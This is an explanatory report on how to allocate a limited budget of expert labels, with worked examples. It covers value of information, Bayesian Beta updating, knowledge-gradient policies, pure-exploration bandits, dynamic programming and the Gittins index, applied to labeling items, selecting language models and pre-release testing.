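# Spending a labeling budget: value of information, bandits and stopping rules for expert annotation

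## What does it mean to spend a labeling budget well?

Expert annotation means paying people with specialist knowledge to judge items. For example, a radiologist reads scans, a lawyer marks clauses in contracts, or a chemist checks a language model's answers to chemistry questions. A label is one judgment by one source about one item. Expert labels are expensive, so whoever commissions them usually has a fixed budget of money, hours or labels, and has to decide which items the experts should see, how many experts should see each, and when to stop. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists have worked on versions of this decision since the 1930s. They agree that a label is worth buying when its expected benefit to a later decision exceeds its price.

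Developers of AI systems now face this decision repeatedly. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers evaluate a model while choosing among versions, at each release and after deployment, and that for unusual tasks only a costly domain expert can do the grading.

### One budget, four purposes

Suppose a team has 1,000 answers written by language models and can afford 200 expert judgments, each a yes (acceptable) or a no. Whether the obvious plan of drawing 200 answers at random and having an expert read each one once is a good one depends on what the team will do with the verdicts.

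Perhaps it wants correct labels on the answers themselves, because it will publish them as a reference set. Success is then the number of answers, out of 1,000, that end up with the right verdict. The random plan settles about 200 and leaves 800 to guesswork. If a cheap source has already given every answer a provisional verdict, expert time is more useful where that verdict is uncertain. Experts also disagree with one another, so some answers need a second or third reading. Chen, Lin and Zhou (2014), in *Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling*, studied this problem for crowds of paid workers. They argue that easy items need few labels, because further ones add little. When money is short, though, the most ambiguous items shouldn't get further labels either, since the labels used on one of them could settle several ordinary ones.

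A team may instead use the same 200 labels to train a classifier that will judge the next 100,000 answers. Each label then matters only for what the classifier learns from it, and paying for labels and then discarding some can even make sense. *Hidden Cartographer* (2026), a study of how to choose training data when experts can annotate only part of a pool, builds an annotated pool of 20% for legal text and then trains on 10%. A team that wanted correct labels for the items themselves would waste money by discarding labels it had paid for.

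Now suppose that the 1,000 answers came from five models, each of which answered the same 200 questions, and that the team has to pick one model. A question on which all five gave the same answer cannot help the team choose, whether the expert marks that answer right or wrong. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025) therefore send the expert the question on which the models still in contention give the least similar answers. The method in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025), which picks among classifiers, often needed fewer than 25 labels to find the best or a near-best one.

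The last purpose is deciding whether to release a model. All 1,000 answers come from a single candidate, and the team needs to know how often it will fail in use. The random plan does reasonably well here, while a clever selection can mislead. Suppose 900 of the answers are routine, with 5% of them wrong, and 100 are contested, with half of them wrong. The true error rate is 9.5%. A team that splits its 200 labels evenly between the two groups will find about 55 errors and, if it simply divides by 200, report an error rate of 27.5%. Kossen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, judge this selection bias to be far more harmful when labels are used to test a model than when they are used to train one. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size corrects the bias (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%). Liu and colleagues use a weighting of this kind, and their estimate is unbiased for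 any division of the labels that gives every group at least one. The correction requires a record of how the team chose the items, so it may be impossible for labels bought for another purpose under a rule nobody wrote down.

Before release, a developer also has to consider types of failure that nobody has yet seen, which an error rate does not measure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that maintains an upper bound on the probability that the next output contains a new type of failure. The developer may stop testing once the bound drops below a chosen threshold. The twentieth instance of a familiar mistake counts fully toward the error rate but provides almost no information for this purpose.

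### Beliefs as counts

To compare ways of spending a labeling budget, the team has to state the probabilities it assigns before the labels arrive, called the prior, and how each label would change them. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

The simplest case is estimating a yes rate $\theta$, such as the share of a model's answers that an expert would accept. Suppose the team initially treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bayes' rule multiplies this flat prior by the probability of the labels the team then observes. One yes has probability $\theta$, so two have probability $\theta^2$, and the posterior is proportional to $\theta^2$. This is a Beta distribution, written Beta$(a,b)$, which has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$ and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. The flat prior is Beta(1,1). Each yes adds one to $a$ and each no adds one to $b$, so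 two yes labels give Beta(3,1), and a no after that gives Beta(3,2).

After two yes labels, the mean moves from 1/2 to 3/4, which is much more cautious than the raw score of 100%. The counts also determine how firm the belief is. Beta(3,1) and Beta(151,51), the team's belief after 150 yes labels out of 200, both have means close to 3/4, but the standard deviation is about 0.19 for the first and 0.03 for the second.

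The team can also learn little about rare failures from 200 labels. If it reads 200 random answers and finds no failures, its posterior for the failure rate is Beta(1,201). The mean is about 0.5%, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1.5%. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 200 would show no failures in such a test more than a third of the time.

Deciding which item to label next requires a prior, as a small example from Chen and colleagues shows. Item A has two yes labels, item B has one yes and one no, and item C has a single yes. The correct verdict is whatever most of the crowd would say, and there is money for one more label. Another label on A would not help, because it cannot overturn the majority. The choice between B and C depends on their true yes rates, which nobody knows. If C's rate is 0.2, another label there raises the expected accuracy of its verdict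 by 0.4. If C's rate is 0.8, another label lowers it by 0.1, since a no would leave a tie and force a coin toss. No choice is best for every possible rate. With a flat prior on each item's rate, B is the best choice, because another label there raises the chance of a correct verdict from 0.50 to about 0.69, while another label on A or C gains nothing on average. This answer depends on the prior, however. Chen and colleagues found that the flat one worked reasonably well in simulations unless one class heavily outnumbered the other.

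A policy is a rule for choosing, given the labels seen so far, which label to buy next or whether to stop. Reading 200 random answers is a policy that makes the same choices whatever the labels are. *Active Model Selection* (Madani, Lizotte and Greiner, 2004) describes a policy called Biased-Robin that responds to the labels. It stays with the same option while that option succeeds and moves to the next one after a failure.

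Much of the theory comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine. An arm is an option that can be sampled, and a pull is one sample of it. If the team is choosing among five models, each model is an arm and each verdict on one of its answers is a pull. If the team wants correct labels on the items, each answer is an arm and repeated readings are its pulls. These terms sometimes don't fit exactly. When an expert writes out the correct answer to a question that all five models attempted, that one label scores all five arms, whereas the standard theory assumes that a pull is informative only about its own arm.

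### Learning first, choosing once

In the classical bandit problem every pull pays. The gambler earns while learning, and each pull of a poor machine is money lost. Cumulative regret adds up these losses. If $\mu^*$ is the mean payoff of the best arm and $I_t$ is the arm pulled in round $t$, the cumulative regret after $n$ rounds is

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n} (\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}).$$

A labeling team usually faces a different problem. It collects its $n$ labels, gets no reward from the labels themselves, and then commits to one arm $J_n$. Only the quality of that final choice matters, and simple regret measures it as $r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}$.

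Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, explain the difference with two medical products. In a trial for a severe disease, the participants are themselves patients and a wrong treatment can seriously harm them, so cumulative regret is the right measure. A company that tests several formulas for a skin cream cares only about the formula it finally sells. Labeling is usually like testing the cream, because an hour spent reading bad answers costs the same as an hour spent reading good ones, and no customer receives either. But if the service is already live and users see the answers while experts grade them, every answer from the worse model reaches a user, and cumulative regret is the right measure again.

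Minimizing regret and picking the better model can require very different allocations of labels. Suppose two models have true yes rates of 0.8 and 0.7, and the team picks whichever scores better after 200 labels. If each model gets 100 labels, the cumulative regret is 10 acceptable answers, and the team picks the worse model about one time in twenty. If the better model gets 190 labels and the other gets 10, the cumulative regret falls to 1, but the team picks the worse model about one time in four, because ten labels give only a rough estimate of that model's yes rate.

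Bubeck and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. With three or more arms and yes/no payoffs, a policy with a better guarantee on cumulative regret has a higher lower bound on its simple regret. Good policies for the classical problem pull each inferior arm only a logarithmic number of times, so their simple regret shrinks no faster than some power of $n$, while dividing the pulls equally makes it shrink exponentially. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012) conclude in their survey, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, that simple regret needs its own algorithms. The theorem describes long runs, however, so a team with 200 labels should apply it with some care. Bubeck and colleagues also found that for small or moderate $n$, policies designed for cumulative regret can beat equal division. The Gittins index, a score computed for each arm that solves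 one form of the earn-while-learning problem exactly, loses its guarantee when a fixed budget of exploration precedes a single choice.

Even simple regret is a harsh measure, because it includes loss that no policy could avoid. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) averages it over the prior and splits it into two parts: the loss that even the best policy would suffer with that budget, and the extra loss from using a worse policy. In an example from the paper, scaled to 200 judgments, a team has 400 candidate prompts (sets of instructions for a model). Each has a 1 in 400 chance of being perfect and is otherwise useless, and one judgment reveals which. The chance that at least one prompt is perfect is about 0.63. The best policy reads 200 different prompts and, if all of them fail, picks an unread one. It finds a perfect prompt with probability 0.40, so the loss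 due to the limited budget is 0.23. A policy that spends all 200 judgments on rereading one prompt succeeds with probability 0.005, which adds a loss of about 0.39. On this account, spending a budget well means keeping the second kind of loss small, since the first shrinks only with a larger budget or better prior knowledge.

### Where the theory comes from

The oldest of the ideas behind spending a labeling budget comes from medicine. In 1933 William Thompson suggested randomizing patients among treatments according to the probability that each was the best. The review *Machine learning applications in drug development* identifies this as the first bandit algorithm. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed quality-control tests at Columbia in which an inspector examines items one at a time and stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient. Wald (1945) made the method public in *Sequential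 Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Howard Raiffa, whom Columbia hired to guide Wald's former students, later published *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) with Robert Schlaifer. In *Decision Analysis*, Raiffa (2002) recalls teaching the standard sampling problem as a tree with four moves: choose an experiment, see the sample, choose an act, learn the truth. Working backwards through the tree gives the expected value of sample information, which is the average gain in the final decision from a given set of observations.

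Research on clinical trials sustained interest in the bandit model, though few trials used it. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, Berry (2025) recalls that he considered bandits ideal models for trials in work that began with his 1971 thesis, and that clinical researchers strongly disagreed. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, give a major reason why such designs remained rare: assigning more patients to the treatment that seems better can sharply reduce a trial's power to detect a real difference.

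The version of this problem closest to labeling arose in the early 2000s from a project with $2 million to build a classifier for cancer subtypes. In *Budgeted Learning of Naïve-Bayes Classifiers*, Lizotte, Madani and Greiner (2003) asked which diagnostic tests to run on which patients before the money ran out. The subtypes were already known, so the project was buying test results rather than labels, but the decision has the same structure. A year later, Madani and colleagues simplified the problem to flipping coins of unknown bias a fixed number of times, with no reward for heads along the way, and then choosing one coin. They were surprised to find no earlier computational study of this problem in the bandit literature.

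## How much is one more label worth?

Raiffa's tree lets us calculate what evidence is worth before we see it. For example, a developer might believe that a new model is safe with probability 0.7. Releasing the model would gain $100,000 if it is safe and lose $300,000 if it is not, while holding it back would gain nothing. The expected value of releasing it is 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $300,000 = −$20,000, so the developer would hold it back. But the developer could pay for an expert review before deciding.

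### Perfect and imperfect evidence

If an infallible expert examined the model, the developer would release it in the 70% of cases where the expert found it safe, gaining 100 each time, and hold it otherwise. The decision would be worth 70 on average instead of 0. This gain of 70 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). If $u(a,\theta)$ is the payoff of action $a$ when the truth is $\theta$, then

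$$\text{EVPI} = E_\theta\big[\max_a u(a,\theta)\big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

In the first term the developer learns the truth before acting, and in the second it acts on its prior. EVPI is the most that any evidence about the decision can be worth, so the developer can refuse a review that costs 80 without asking how accurate it is. Health economists use the same quantity, multiplied by the number of patients the decision will affect.

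Real experts make mistakes. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) replaces the truth with an imperfect observation $y$, such as a reviewer's verdict:

$$\text{EVSI} = E_y\Big[\max_a E\big[u(a,\theta)\mid y\big]\Big] - \max_a E_\theta\big[u(a,\theta)\big].$$

Suppose a reviewer gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the model is safe or not. The probability that the model is safe and the reviewer passes it is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that it is unsafe and the reviewer passes it is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Otherwise the reviewer rejects the model and the developer holds it, as it would have without a review. The review is therefore worth 0.63 × 100 − 0.03 × 300 = 54. For a reviewer who is right 60% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.42 and 0.12, so the review is worth only 42 − 36 = 6.

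In this example, a reviewer with accuracy $q$ is worth $160q - 90$, as long as that number is positive. The basic argument for paying expert rates is that, if reviewers err independently, it takes a majority vote of about 40 reviewers with 60% accuracy to match one reviewer with 90% accuracy.

### Labels that cannot change the decision

The developer breaks even on a release when the model is safe with probability 0.75, since 0.75 × 100 = 0.25 × 300. Suppose the only available reviewer is right 55% of the time. If this reviewer passes the model, the developer's belief that it is safe rises from 0.70 to 0.74, which is still below 0.75. The developer holds the model whatever the reviewer decides, so the review is worth nothing, even though the verdict is evidence about whether the model is safe.

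In general, a label that cannot change a decision has no value for that decision. *Free Information Acquisition* (2023), an economics paper, states this in terms of instrumental value, which information lacks if it leaves a person's choice unchanged. A label's value for every decision it will serve counts, so a verdict that cannot affect the release may still be valuable for training a classifier.

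Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the first unit of information is often worth the least, whereas economists usually expect diminishing returns, with the first unit of a good worth the most. Whitmeyer (2024) explains why in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. When there are finitely many actions, each one is the best choice over a whole region of beliefs. If the current belief lies inside such a region, a small amount of evidence cannot move it out and is therefore worthless. The value of information is then not concave.

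For example, one review from a 55% reviewer is worth 0, but two independent ones are together worth about 3, because if both reviewers pass the model, the developer's belief reaches 0.78 and it releases the model. Ten are worth about 12. A developer who values reviews one at a time will never buy the first, and so will miss the value of buying several.

Whitmeyer shows that the problem disappears if the buyer can choose the best kind of evidence for a given quantity of information. He measures quantity by how far the evidence is expected to move beliefs, for instance by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. By that measure, one 55% review contains as much information as a 0.7% chance of an infallible one, but the review is worth nothing and the chance is worth about 0.5. So a developer with 145 such models would do better to have an infallible expert examine one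 of them, picked at random, than to have a 55% reviewer look at each. This comparison ignores price, and an infallible review may cost far more than 145 quick ones, or may not exist.

### The value of a label on one item

Unlike the release decision, which has a single unknown, a labeling job has one for every item. Chen and colleagues worked out what a label is worth in that case. Their model has $K$ items and a budget of $T$ labels, each at the same price. Item $i$ has a yes rate $\theta_i$, the share of a large pool of workers who would say yes to it, and the correct verdict is yes if $\theta_i$ is at least 1/2. The model assumes that all workers are equally reliable, so they disagree only because an item is ambiguous. For example, nearly all workers will agree that a photograph of a 40-year-old shows an adult, but they will split over an 18-year-old. Applied to expert annotation, the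 model treats the majority view of the profession as the truth, so it cannot detect a mistake that most experts share.

Suppose the posterior for an item is Beta$(a,b)$, and let $I(a,b)$ be the probability that its yes rate is at least 1/2. The best verdict is yes if $a > b$ and no if $a < b$, which under a flat prior is just the majority vote. That verdict is correct with probability $h(a,b) = \max\{I(a,b),\, 1 - I(a,b)\}$. The next label will be a yes with probability $a/(a+b)$, so one more label raises the expected number of correct verdicts by

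$$R(a,b) = \frac{a}{a+b}\,h(a+1,b) + \frac{b}{a+b}\,h(a,b+1) - h(a,b).$$

This is the EVSI of a single label, measured in correct verdicts. The knowledge gradient policy always buys the label with the highest $R$. It is optimal when only one label remains to be bought, because there are no later purchases to plan for.

The formula shows why, as found earlier, only item B of Chen and colleagues' three items is worth another label. Under a flat prior, the posteriors are Beta(3,1) for item A (two yes labels), Beta(2,2) for item B (one yes and one no) and Beta(2,1) for item C (one yes).

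- For A, the yes verdict is currently correct with probability 7/8. Another yes, which has probability 3/4, raises this to 15/16, and a no lowers it to 11/16. The average change is 3/4 × 1/16 − 1/4 × 3/16 = 0.
- For B, the verdict is a coin toss. Either label raises the probability of a correct verdict to 11/16, a gain of 3/16.
- For C, the probability is 3/4. A yes (probability 2/3) raises it to 7/8 and a no lowers it to 1/2, and the average change is again 0.

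The zeros are instances of the rule about decisions. A no on item C would only bring the counts level, at which point yes is still as good a verdict as no, so no single label can give the team a reason to change its mind. Chen and colleagues proved that this holds in general. When $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers, $R(a,b)$ is zero unless $a = b$. For a tied item it is

$$R(a,a) = \binom{2a-1}{a}\Big/4^a,$$

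which gives 1/4 for an item that nobody has labeled, 3/16 after one yes and one no, and 5/32 after two of each.

A team can convert these numbers to dollars once it knows what a correct verdict is worth to it. If a correct verdict is worth $100, a label on item B is worth $18.75, so it is worth buying from an expert who charges $10 but not from one who charges $30.

### Why looking one step ahead fails

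The knowledge gradient is myopic, meaning it looks only one step ahead, so it undervalues item C. One more label on C is worth nothing because it can't change the verdict, but two will change it from yes to no if both are no. That happens with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, and the posterior is then Beta(2,3), for which no is the correct verdict with probability 11/16 and yes with probability 5/16. Switching the verdict then gains 6/16, so two labels on C are worth 1/6 × 6/16 = 1/16. The same calculation for the other items gives the following values, in expected correct verdicts.

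| Item | Posterior | Chance the verdict is correct now | Value of one label | Value of two | Value of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Beta(3,1) | 7/8 | 0 | 0 | 1/64 |
| B | Beta(2,2) | 1/2 | 3/16 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| C | Beta(2,1) | 3/4 | 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |

With three labels, a team could put one on B and two on C and gain 3/16 + 1/16 = 1/4. The knowledge gradient also starts with B. After that no item is tied, so one more label on any item has zero value and the policy has no basis for choosing. If it defaults to the first item on the list, the other two labels go to A and the team gains only 3/16.

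The loss can be much worse. Chen and colleagues proved that this deterministic version of the knowledge gradient buys one label for each tied item and then labels the first item on the list forever, however large the budget. Once each tied item has received a label, every item has unequal counts and a value of zero, so the policy picks the first item by default. If the new label makes that item's counts equal, it becomes the only item with a positive value and the policy picks it again. If not, all the values are still zero and the policy again defaults to the first item. A team with 1,000 unlabeled answers would buy one label for each and then spend the rest of its budget on the first answer.

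Breaking ties at random avoids this problem, but the policy then behaves much like random selection, and in Chen and colleagues' simulations it did only slightly better.

Other models can fail in the same way. *Light at the End of the Tunnel* (Kamar and Horvitz, 2013) studies Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify galaxies from images. The software could predict a galaxy's class with 88% accuracy from the image alone, and with 98% accuracy after a large number of votes. For each galaxy, it had to decide whether to ask another volunteer or stop. On a test set of 1,000 galaxies, methods that considered only the next vote did exactly as well as collecting no votes, because no single vote could overturn the software's initial prediction. Kamar and Horvitz simulated long sequences of future votes and valued each sequence as a whole. When votes were very cheap, their method matched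 the accuracy of collecting every vote while using 54% of the available volunteers.

Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (2013), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, a reissue of work from the early 1990s, explain that designers of expert systems used the one-step calculation as a compromise because an exact calculation has to consider every possible sequence of observations. They proposed approximating the value of a long sequence with the statistics of large samples. One-step choices have proven limits on their error when each observation adds less than the one before, but Kamar and Horvitz argue that many real problems lack this property.

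*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) recommends a simple check, which is to compute the knowledge gradient for one measurement and then for two repeated measurements treated as one. If the value increases, the one-step figure is a poor guide. The paper warns that this is almost guaranteed when outcomes are successes or failures, as most expert labels are, and compares relying on a single such outcome to judging a baseball player after one at bat. The remedy is to value labels in bundles. Dividing each bundle's value by its size gives 3/16 per label for B, 1/32 for C (in a bundle of two) and 1/192 for A (in a bundle of three), which ranks the items sensibly.

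When the value of labels is non-concave, it can also be a mistake to test every candidate equally. In *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*, Frazier and Powell found that when choosing the best of many identical alternatives with a limited measurement budget, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread the budget evenly. Suppose a team has ten models, a flat prior on each model's yes rate, and ten labels. If it gives each model one label and picks one that scored a yes, the expected yes rate of its choice is 0.67. If it tests only five models with two labels each and picks the one with the best score, the expected rate is 0.72. With five labels on each of two models, it is 0.64.

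### The optimistic knowledge gradient

Chen and colleagues' repair is a small change to the formula. A label on an item can have two results, and the knowledge gradient averages the gains from them. The optimistic knowledge gradient uses the larger of the two gains instead:

$$R^+(a,b) = \max\{h(a+1,b),\, h(a,b+1)\} - h(a,b).$$

When $a \geq b$, this equals $\binom{a+b-1}{a}/2^{a+b}$, and the formula for $a < b$ is the same with $a$ and $b$ exchanged. Item B scores 3/16, C scores 1/8 and A scores 1/16, so there is now a clear order. With three labels to spend on these items, the policy gains 1/4, the same as the better plan above.

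The score ignores the less favorable result, so it doesn't measure the value of a label. It is useful because it is positive for any counts, and the proof that the policy works in the long run depends on this. An item's score falls toward zero as it accumulates labels. Suppose some item received only finitely many labels while the budget grew without limit. Its score would stay fixed at a positive number, and the scores of the items that kept receiving labels would eventually drop below it. The policy would then have to choose the neglected item, a contradiction. So every item keeps receiving labels as the budget grows, the share of yes labels on each converges to its true yes rate, and every verdict ends up correct (except for items with a yes rate of exactly 1/2, which have probability zero under the prior).

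Statisticians call such a policy consistent. Chen and colleagues describe consistency as the minimum that a good policy should guarantee, and reading every item equally often is also consistent. Using the optimistic result matters, though. They proved that a pessimistic version, which uses the smaller gain, gets stuck on the first item under a flat prior, just as the knowledge gradient does.

The policy needs one score per item at each step, so its running time is proportional to $K \times T$. The best method that Chen and colleagues knew for computing a Gittins index over a fixed budget takes time proportional to $T^6$. Dynamic programming would find the exact optimum, but it takes too much computation for all but small problems.

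Experiments suggest that the policy does well with limited budgets. In one simulation, Chen and colleagues gave it 21 items with yes rates spaced evenly from 0 to 1. With an average of five labels per item, it gave fewer labels to the most ambiguous items than to moderately ambiguous ones, such as those with yes rates of 0.35 or 0.6. The item at exactly 0.5 received the most labels only when the budget reached 50 labels per item. Chen and colleagues had argued for this behavior, and the policy produced it without knowing the yes rates.

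They then compared policies on 50 simulated items with budgets of 100 to 1,000 labels, drawing the yes rates from five distributions. The optimistic knowledge gradient was the most accurate in most settings. A method based on the Gittins index matched it when many items were ambiguous, and an earlier heuristic for repeated labeling matched it when most items were easy.

The test on real data used 800 pairs of sentences. Ten workers had judged whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, and the researchers replayed these recorded labels as if they were buying them. When they treated all workers as equally reliable, the optimistic knowledge gradient, the Gittins method and the heuristic all did well, with the Gittins method slightly ahead. The Gittins method took 25.9 seconds to compute for 1,600 labels and 130.7 seconds for 8,000, compared with 1.1 and 5.5 seconds for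 the optimistic knowledge gradient. An expert takes minutes over each label, so two minutes of computing would add little to the total time, and a team commissioning expert work could choose the Gittins method for its accuracy. The paper's best result, 92.05% accuracy from 40% of the labels, came from a version that also estimated how reliable each worker was.

### When the prior is wrong

All these policies start from a prior, and the flat one works reasonably well unless one class heavily outnumbers the other. In simulations, Chen and colleagues drew the yes rates of 50 items from each of four distributions, then ran the optimistic knowledge gradient once with the true distribution as its prior and once with the flat one. The lopsided distribution was Beta(4,1), under which the average yes rate is 0.8 and yes is the correct verdict for about 94% of items. In that case, the flat prior needed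 at least 800 labels, or 16 per item, to catch up with the true one.

A team that knows the true distribution can mark every item yes without buying any labels and be right 94% of the time. A team with a flat prior that buys one label for each item and follows it will be right only 81% of the time, because a fifth of the labels are no and most of those fall on items for which yes is correct. The handicap is so large because the second team has to buy many more labels to match the accuracy the first team has with none.

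Expert annotation is often lopsided in this way, because most answers from a good model are acceptable. Chen and colleagues suggest first labeling every item equally often to estimate the prior, if the budget allows. Otherwise a team can mix several priors, including one that leans toward yes and one that leans toward no, or re-estimate the prior as labels come in.

### Later comparisons

Other researchers have since used the optimistic knowledge gradient as a baseline and beaten it. Tao, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret*, treated the same task as a bandit problem in which the goal is to decide whether each arm's mean lies above 1/2. Their policy needs no prior. It always labels the item with the lowest value of

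$$\alpha\, n_i \hat\Delta_i^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln n_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the number of labels that item $i$ has received, $\hat\Delta_i$ is the distance between its observed yes share and 1/2, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term is large for items with a clear verdict, and the second discourages the policy from pouring labels into a hopeless one. In simulations it made fewer errors than the optimistic knowledge gradient. The gap was small when no item was very close to 1/2 and larger when some were.

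Tao and colleagues also proved a guarantee for finite budgets, which Chen and colleagues had left open. But it applies only from about 40 labels per item, and the significance tests in the simulations used between 100 and 10,000. Few buyers of expert labels can afford even 40 per item, so the results have little relevance to them.

*Restless Bandits with Many Arms* (2021) compares policies for classifying 1,000 images in seven rounds of labeling. Each round covers at most 250 images, so the budget is fewer than two labels per image. The paper's own policy first solves a simplified problem in which the budget has to hold only on average. For each possible record of labels, the solution gives the share of images with that record to label in each round. This policy misclassified at most one more image than the best possible policy would. The optimistic knowledge gradient misclassified at least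 eight more images than the paper's policy, and the plain knowledge gradient did about as badly. The plain version may have matched the optimistic one here because each round's 250 labels have to be spread over many images, which keeps it from getting stuck on one. A loss of eight images in 1,000 is modest, but for both versions it appears to grow in proportion to the number of images.

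## Can the best labeling plan be computed?

The knowledge gradient and related methods are used in place of an exact calculation, dynamic programming, which finds the best plan by working backwards. It first computes the best use of the last label in every situation the team might face by then, then does the same for the label before that, and so on back to the first.

### Working backwards from the last label

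Madani and colleagues give an example with coins that is small enough to work by hand and applies equally to models. A team has to pick one of three models and has two labels left to spend, each a verdict on one answer from one model. Nobody has tested model 1, so its yes rate has the flat prior, Beta(1,1). Model 2 has four yes labels and one no, which gives Beta(5,2) with a mean of 0.714. Model 3 has 20 yes labels and 10 no, which gives Beta(21,11) with a mean of 0.656. With no more labels, the team would pick model 2.

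Suppose the team spends the first label on model 1 and gets a yes, which raises that model's mean to 2/3. If the team labels model 1 again, another yes raises the mean to 0.750 and makes model 1 the choice, while a no leaves model 2 as the choice. The expected yes rate of the chosen model is then 2/3 × 0.750 + 1/3 × 0.714 = 0.738. Spending the last label on model 2 instead gives 0.726, and a label on model 3 cannot change the choice.

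Now suppose the first label was a no. Model 1's mean drops to 1/3, which puts it out of contention, and the last label is most useful on model 2. A yes raises model 2's mean to 0.750. A no lowers it to 0.625, so the team switches to model 3, whose mean is 0.656. The expected result is 5/7 × 0.750 + 2/7 × 0.656 = 0.723.

The two outcomes of the first label are equally likely, so starting with model 1 is worth 0.731. The same calculation gives 0.725 for starting with model 2 and 0.723 for starting with model 3. The best plan therefore starts with model 1, the untested model, and uses the result to choose which model gets the second label. This plan does better than any fixed division of the two labels.

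For a team that wants correct verdicts on $K$ items, Chen and colleagues take the whole table of counts as the state, $S = ((a_1,b_1),\dots,(a_K,b_K))$. The team can forget everything else about the past, because the counts determine both the current verdicts and the chances of each possible next label. Let $V_t(S)$ be the largest gain in expected correct verdicts that the remaining labels can bring once $t$ labels have arrived. After the last label $V_T(S) = 0$, and before it

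$$V_t(S) = \max_i \Big[ R(a_i,b_i) + \tfrac{a_i}{a_i+b_i}\, V_{t+1}(S + \text{yes}_i) + \tfrac{b_i}{a_i+b_i}\, V_{t+1}(S + \text{no}_i) \Big].$$

Here $R$ is the expected gain from a single label, as in the previous section, and $S + \text{yes}_i$ is the table with one more yes for item $i$. The knowledge gradient keeps only the first term.

### How many situations there are

The best plan is hard to compute because there are so many possible tables of counts. After $t$ labels on $K$ items, there are $\binom{t+2K-1}{2K-1}$ of them. With 10 items and 20 labels, that is $\binom{39}{19}$, or about 69 billion, for the last stage alone.

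If all ten items start from the same prior, it doesn't matter which item has which counts, and merging the equivalent tables leaves fewer than 560,000. This doesn't work when a cheap model has already given each item its own prior. Even with a shared prior, more than $10^{27}$ tables would remain after merging for the 1,000 answers and 200 labels from the beginning of this report.

The exact plan is hard to compute mainly because of the number of options. Madani and colleagues point out that when this number is fixed, the work grows only polynomially with the budget. With 200 labels and two models, there are 1.4 million possible tables at the last stage, so a laptop can compute the exact plan. With three models there are 2.9 billion, and with five about $1.8 \times 10^{15}$.

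A problem with a huge number of states isn't necessarily hard, because a good method may not need to visit them all. The classical bandit problem, in which every pull yields a reward, has just as many states, yet John Gittins solved one version of it in the 1970s. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, retell the story of a researcher who heard that someone had solved the problem and replied that it was "not of such a nature that it can be solved".

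### The Gittins index

In that version the gambler plays forever, and a reward that arrives $t$ rounds from now counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The Gittins index of an arm in state $s$ is

$$G(s) = \max_{\tau \geq 1} \frac{E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\big]}{E\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\big]},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from the arm's pull at time $t$ and $\tau$ is a stopping rule, which decides after each pull whether to go on. The ratio is discounted reward divided by discounted time, and the index is the best ratio that any stopping rule achieves.

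Suppose a prompt has a 10% chance of being perfect, with a reward of 1 on every use, and otherwise always gives 0. Let $\gamma = 0.9$. A gambler who always stops after one pull gets a ratio of discounted reward to discounted time of 0.1. Now suppose the gambler stops at the first failure instead. With probability 0.1 the prompt is perfect and the gambler plays forever, for a discounted reward of 10 over a discounted time of 10. With probability 0.9 the gambler gets nothing and stops after one round. The ratio is (0.1 × 10)/(0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.53. No stopping rule does better, so the index is 0.53, and the gambler should try this prompt before one that gives a reward of 0.5 every time.

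Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes an arm's index as the highest price a rational player would pay per round to play that arm with the right to stop at any time. Gittins proved that always pulling the arm with the highest index maximizes expected discounted reward. The player can therefore solve one small problem per arm instead of one enormous problem for all the arms.

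A proof that Richard Weber published in 1992 builds on the price interpretation. In the proof, each machine charges a rent per pull equal to its index, which makes playing it exactly a fair bet. When results become so poor that the gambler would walk away, the owner cuts the rent to the new, lower index, so rents never rise. No strategy makes an expected profit against fair rents, so expected winnings can never exceed the expected rent paid. A gambler who always plays the machine with the highest rent breaks even, because this strategy never abandons a machine during a good run. It also pays the largest rents first, when discounting shrinks them least, which makes the expected total rent as high as possible. Since the gambler's expected winnings equal that rent, they are also as high as possible.

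The proof requires each machine's sequence of rents to be the same whatever the gambler does elsewhere. The machines must therefore be independent, and a machine must not change while nobody plays it. Retraining a model between rounds would violate the second assumption. The fair rent also must not depend on the date. Geometric discounting over an infinite horizon ensures this, because the future looks the same from every round apart from a constant factor.

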